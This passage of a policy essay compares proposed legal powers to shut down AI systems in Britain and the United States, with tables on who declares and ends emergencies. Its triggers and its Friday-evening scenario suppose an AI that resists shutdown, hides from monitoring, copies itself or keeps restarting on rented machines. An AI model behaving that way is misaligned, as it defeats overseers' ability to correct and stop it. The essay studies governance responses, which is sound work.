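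Sobel's clause, *"Last-resort" powers in respect of data centres and AI models* (UK Parliament, 2026), would let ministers write regulations giving the Secretary of State shutdown powers, which nobody could use until the regulations existed. To use them, the Secretary of State would need reasonable grounds to believe that an AI system had helped to compromise an important computer network and that the compromise posed a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk means a reasonable likelihood of large-scale disruption to essential services, significant damage to national security, or severe harm to human life on a large scale.

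This is a much higher bar than the American one. The phrase "reasonable grounds" is also similar to the wording of the wartime regulation in *Liversidge*, but a British court today would probably require the minister to show those grounds, not merely claim to have them.

Within seven days of a shutdown, the minister would have to give Parliament a report with reasons and try to arrange a debate in each House. Members could criticise the order but would not vote on whether it should continue. The order would have no end date, and a data centre could reopen only after reporting the incident and taking steps to prevent another. Regulations would also require data centres to install the necessary equipment, keep a secure channel open to the minister and hold regular emergency exercises. These duties come closer to Scarry's idea of rehearsed consent than anything in the American bill, though only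 companies would be required to take part in the exercises.

Attackers could also target the channel and the equipment. A forged direction could close a data centre that hospitals depend on, which would be worse than losing one model, so the exercises should include fake directions.

Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, proposed a revised version in the House of Lords, which appears in UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026). It would put duties on AI providers as well as data centres, with a penalty of up to two years in prison for breaking them. ITPro's *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security* quotes him calling the powers a "vital safety net" and adds that British firms also need to rely less on foreign technology. Closing a data centre in Britain would not shut down models that run abroad, which British hospitals may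 be using.

Both versions have a drafting problem. The right to apply to the High Court, which could cancel an order or award compensation, covers only a secondary power to act against apparent breaches of the regulations, for example by closing premises. A company that received an ordinary shutdown direction would have to rely on general judicial review, in which judges do not usually reconsider the decision itself. Clement-Jones's version also has a numbering error, so its clause on court relief refers to the subsection on prison terms.

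The same list has two proposals that would reduce the need for emergency orders. One, also from Clement-Jones, would let the AI Security Institute set safety standards for frontier systems that threaten essential services, and suspend systems that fail them. The company would get notice and could appeal. The other, from Baroness Kidron, would require companies to show, before releasing AI services covered by the Bill, that the services cannot cross certain "red lines", such as evading shutdown or copying themselves. But a company can only show that testers did not find an ability, which does not prove that the system lacks it.

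The government has preferred its own amendments. One group, in UK Parliament's *Third Marshalled List of Amendments to Be Moved in Grand Committee* (2026), would let ministers order an organisation to stop using a supplier's product if it created a risk to national security. A minister could presumably tell a water company to disconnect an AI model, but could not use this power to make the developer shut the model down. Ministers would first have to make regulations listing who could receive such orders. In urgent cases they could make the regulations immediately, but these would lapse after 28 days, not counting parliamentary breaks of more than four days, unless both Houses approved them. The government has therefore accepted a parliamentary vote for this milder power, but the shutdown clauses do not include one.

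On 19 October the government tabled another amendment to help it understand how AI-related cyber incidents happen and prevent repeats, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, warned that it would give ministers very broad discretion to inspect and test AI companies anywhere in the world. That breadth is a fair concern, but a minister would also need inspections to establish reasonable grounds for a shutdown.

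According to Mondaq's *Cyber Security And Resilience Bill*, the Bill is at Report stage in the Lords, one of its final stages. If the Lords added a shutdown clause, the Commons could still remove it.

### The two sets of proposals

Gevao's *Preparing for AI Emergencies* summarises a September 2025 report by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, which found that the government lacked "the necessary powers to intervene in a crisis" and relied too much on voluntary commitments. The centre wanted ministers to be able to demand information from AI companies, direct their actions and restrict access to models. Companies would have to report serious incidents and take part in regular tests of the country's response. The centre wanted these powers in a separate AI bill, which the government has yet to introduce.

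On paper, the Civil Contingencies Act already lets ministers do much of this once an emergency has begun. The centre's case for new powers is stronger when it comes to gathering information, because ministers cannot use the Act to require information months beforehand. The case is also stronger if ministers would avoid using the Act, as they did during Covid.

Frazier has the opposite worry, that fear of AI will make emergency powers seem normal before any emergency has happened. Besides independent findings and a vote within about 14 days, his essay for the Cato Institute proposes that legislatures list the tools a governor may use in an AI incident, leaving out the most sweeping ones, such as commandeering property and suspending unrelated laws. This answers much of the objection about normalising emergencies, because a governor with a narrow power to deal with an escaped system has less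 excuse to declare a general emergency. But if the narrow power were easy to use, officials might still get into the habit of using it, so each order should be public and should expire.

| | H.R. 9917 | UK "last-resort" clauses | Centre for Long-Term Resilience | Frazier's limits for governors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Resisting shutdown, hiding from monitoring, an unintended goal, or major unintended harm, all outside testing | Reasonable grounds to believe an AI-related compromise poses a catastrophic risk | An acute AI incident | Objective, verifiable findings, possibly from an independent body |
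| Who declares | Homeland Security Secretary, after consulting two others | Secretary of State | The government | Governor |
| Who wields | The same Secretary | The same minister | The government | The same governor |
| What it allows | Limiting, suspending or shutting down a large developer's system | Shutting down data centres or widely used AI systems | Demanding information, directing companies, restricting access to models | Only tools that the legislature has listed |
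| How it ends | No end date; company may go to court | No end date; report to Parliament in seven days; some access to the High Court | Not specified in Gevao's summary | Lapses after about 14 days without a vote; each renewal needs new evidence |

All four proposals would let whoever declares the emergency also use the emergency power, which Rossiter's rules forbid. Frazier's proposal comes closest to separating those roles, because the governor would depend on someone else's findings.

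### A Friday evening

Suppose engineers at a large American developer try to withdraw a model that many businesses use, but it keeps restarting itself on machines the company rents. Nobody outside the company has suffered harm. It is Friday evening, day 0, and the proposed law is already in force.

A fifth version, also worth testing, takes the trigger from H.R. 9917 and adds a shortened form of Ackerman's rising majorities. The Secretary's order would last seven days. Congress could extend it for 30 days by a simple majority, for another 30 with 60% of each house, and for each 30 days after that with 70%.

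| Law | Who decides on day 1 | Day 7 | Day 14 | Day 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H.R. 9917 | The company, until the Secretary learns of the problem | The Secretary; an unanswered petition now counts as refused | The Secretary, unless judges have paused the order | The Secretary; last day to ask the court for review |
| UK clauses | Secretary of State | Secretary of State, after reporting to Parliament | Secretary of State, unless judges intervene | The same |
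| Centre for Long-Term Resilience | The government | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |
| Frazier's limits | Governor, once there are independent findings | Governor | State legislature | State legislature |
| Rising majorities | The Secretary | Congress, by simple majority | That vote still applies | 60% of each house, which voted on day 37 |

The entries for H.R. 9917 from day 7 assume that the Secretary gave the order on Friday night. The Secretary could do so because a system's resistance to shutdown is sufficient grounds, even without damage. But the company could legally say nothing until day 15. The British list has a better model, Baroness Harding's proposal that regulated organisations report cyber threats and near misses within 72 hours. Even that seems too slow for a system that resists shutdown, and a telephone call within an hour or two would be little trouble for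 the company.

The order would also go to the developer, which already wants the model off but cannot shut it down. It should go instead to the owner of the rented machines, but H.R. 9917 would not cover that owner unless it were also a large seller of AI. The threat of a fine would not help either, since the failure would probably count as a technical defect, with 30 days to fix it.

If the machines were in Britain, the clauses proposed there would apply, because they cover data centres directly. The AI system restarting itself might count as a compromise of the data centre's network, but the minister would still need evidence that a catastrophe was reasonably likely, and there might be none on Friday. The operator could switch off its machines voluntarily, which is how most cases like this would probably end. A minister would need the power mainly if the operator refused because other customers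 were using the same building.

Under Frazier's rules, an American governor could not act on the company's warning alone. Someone independent would have to confirm it over the weekend, which is realistic only if the state had experts on call with access to the company's logs. The legislature would have to ratify the declaration by day 14, and because many state legislatures sit for only part of the year, the governor might have to call a special session. The list of permitted tools would also have to allow an order to a data centre or a power company, or the ban on commandeering property might rule out the one step that would work.

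Under the version with rising majorities, 41 senators could end the order on day 37. In the United States each extension would need to be a law signed by the president, but he would normally be glad to extend his own officials' power. The risk is that a minority could release a system that was still dangerous. This would not matter in the Friday case, because the company wants the model off and would keep it off when the order lapsed.

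If the company denied the danger and wanted to restart, legislators would by then have had five weeks to look at the evidence, and an ordinary regulator could take over the case, as Clement-Jones's clause on the AI Security Institute would allow in Britain. The regulator could keep the system suspended under published standards, and the company could appeal. The emergency order would be over, and keeping a dangerous model switched off would not require 60 votes in the Senate.
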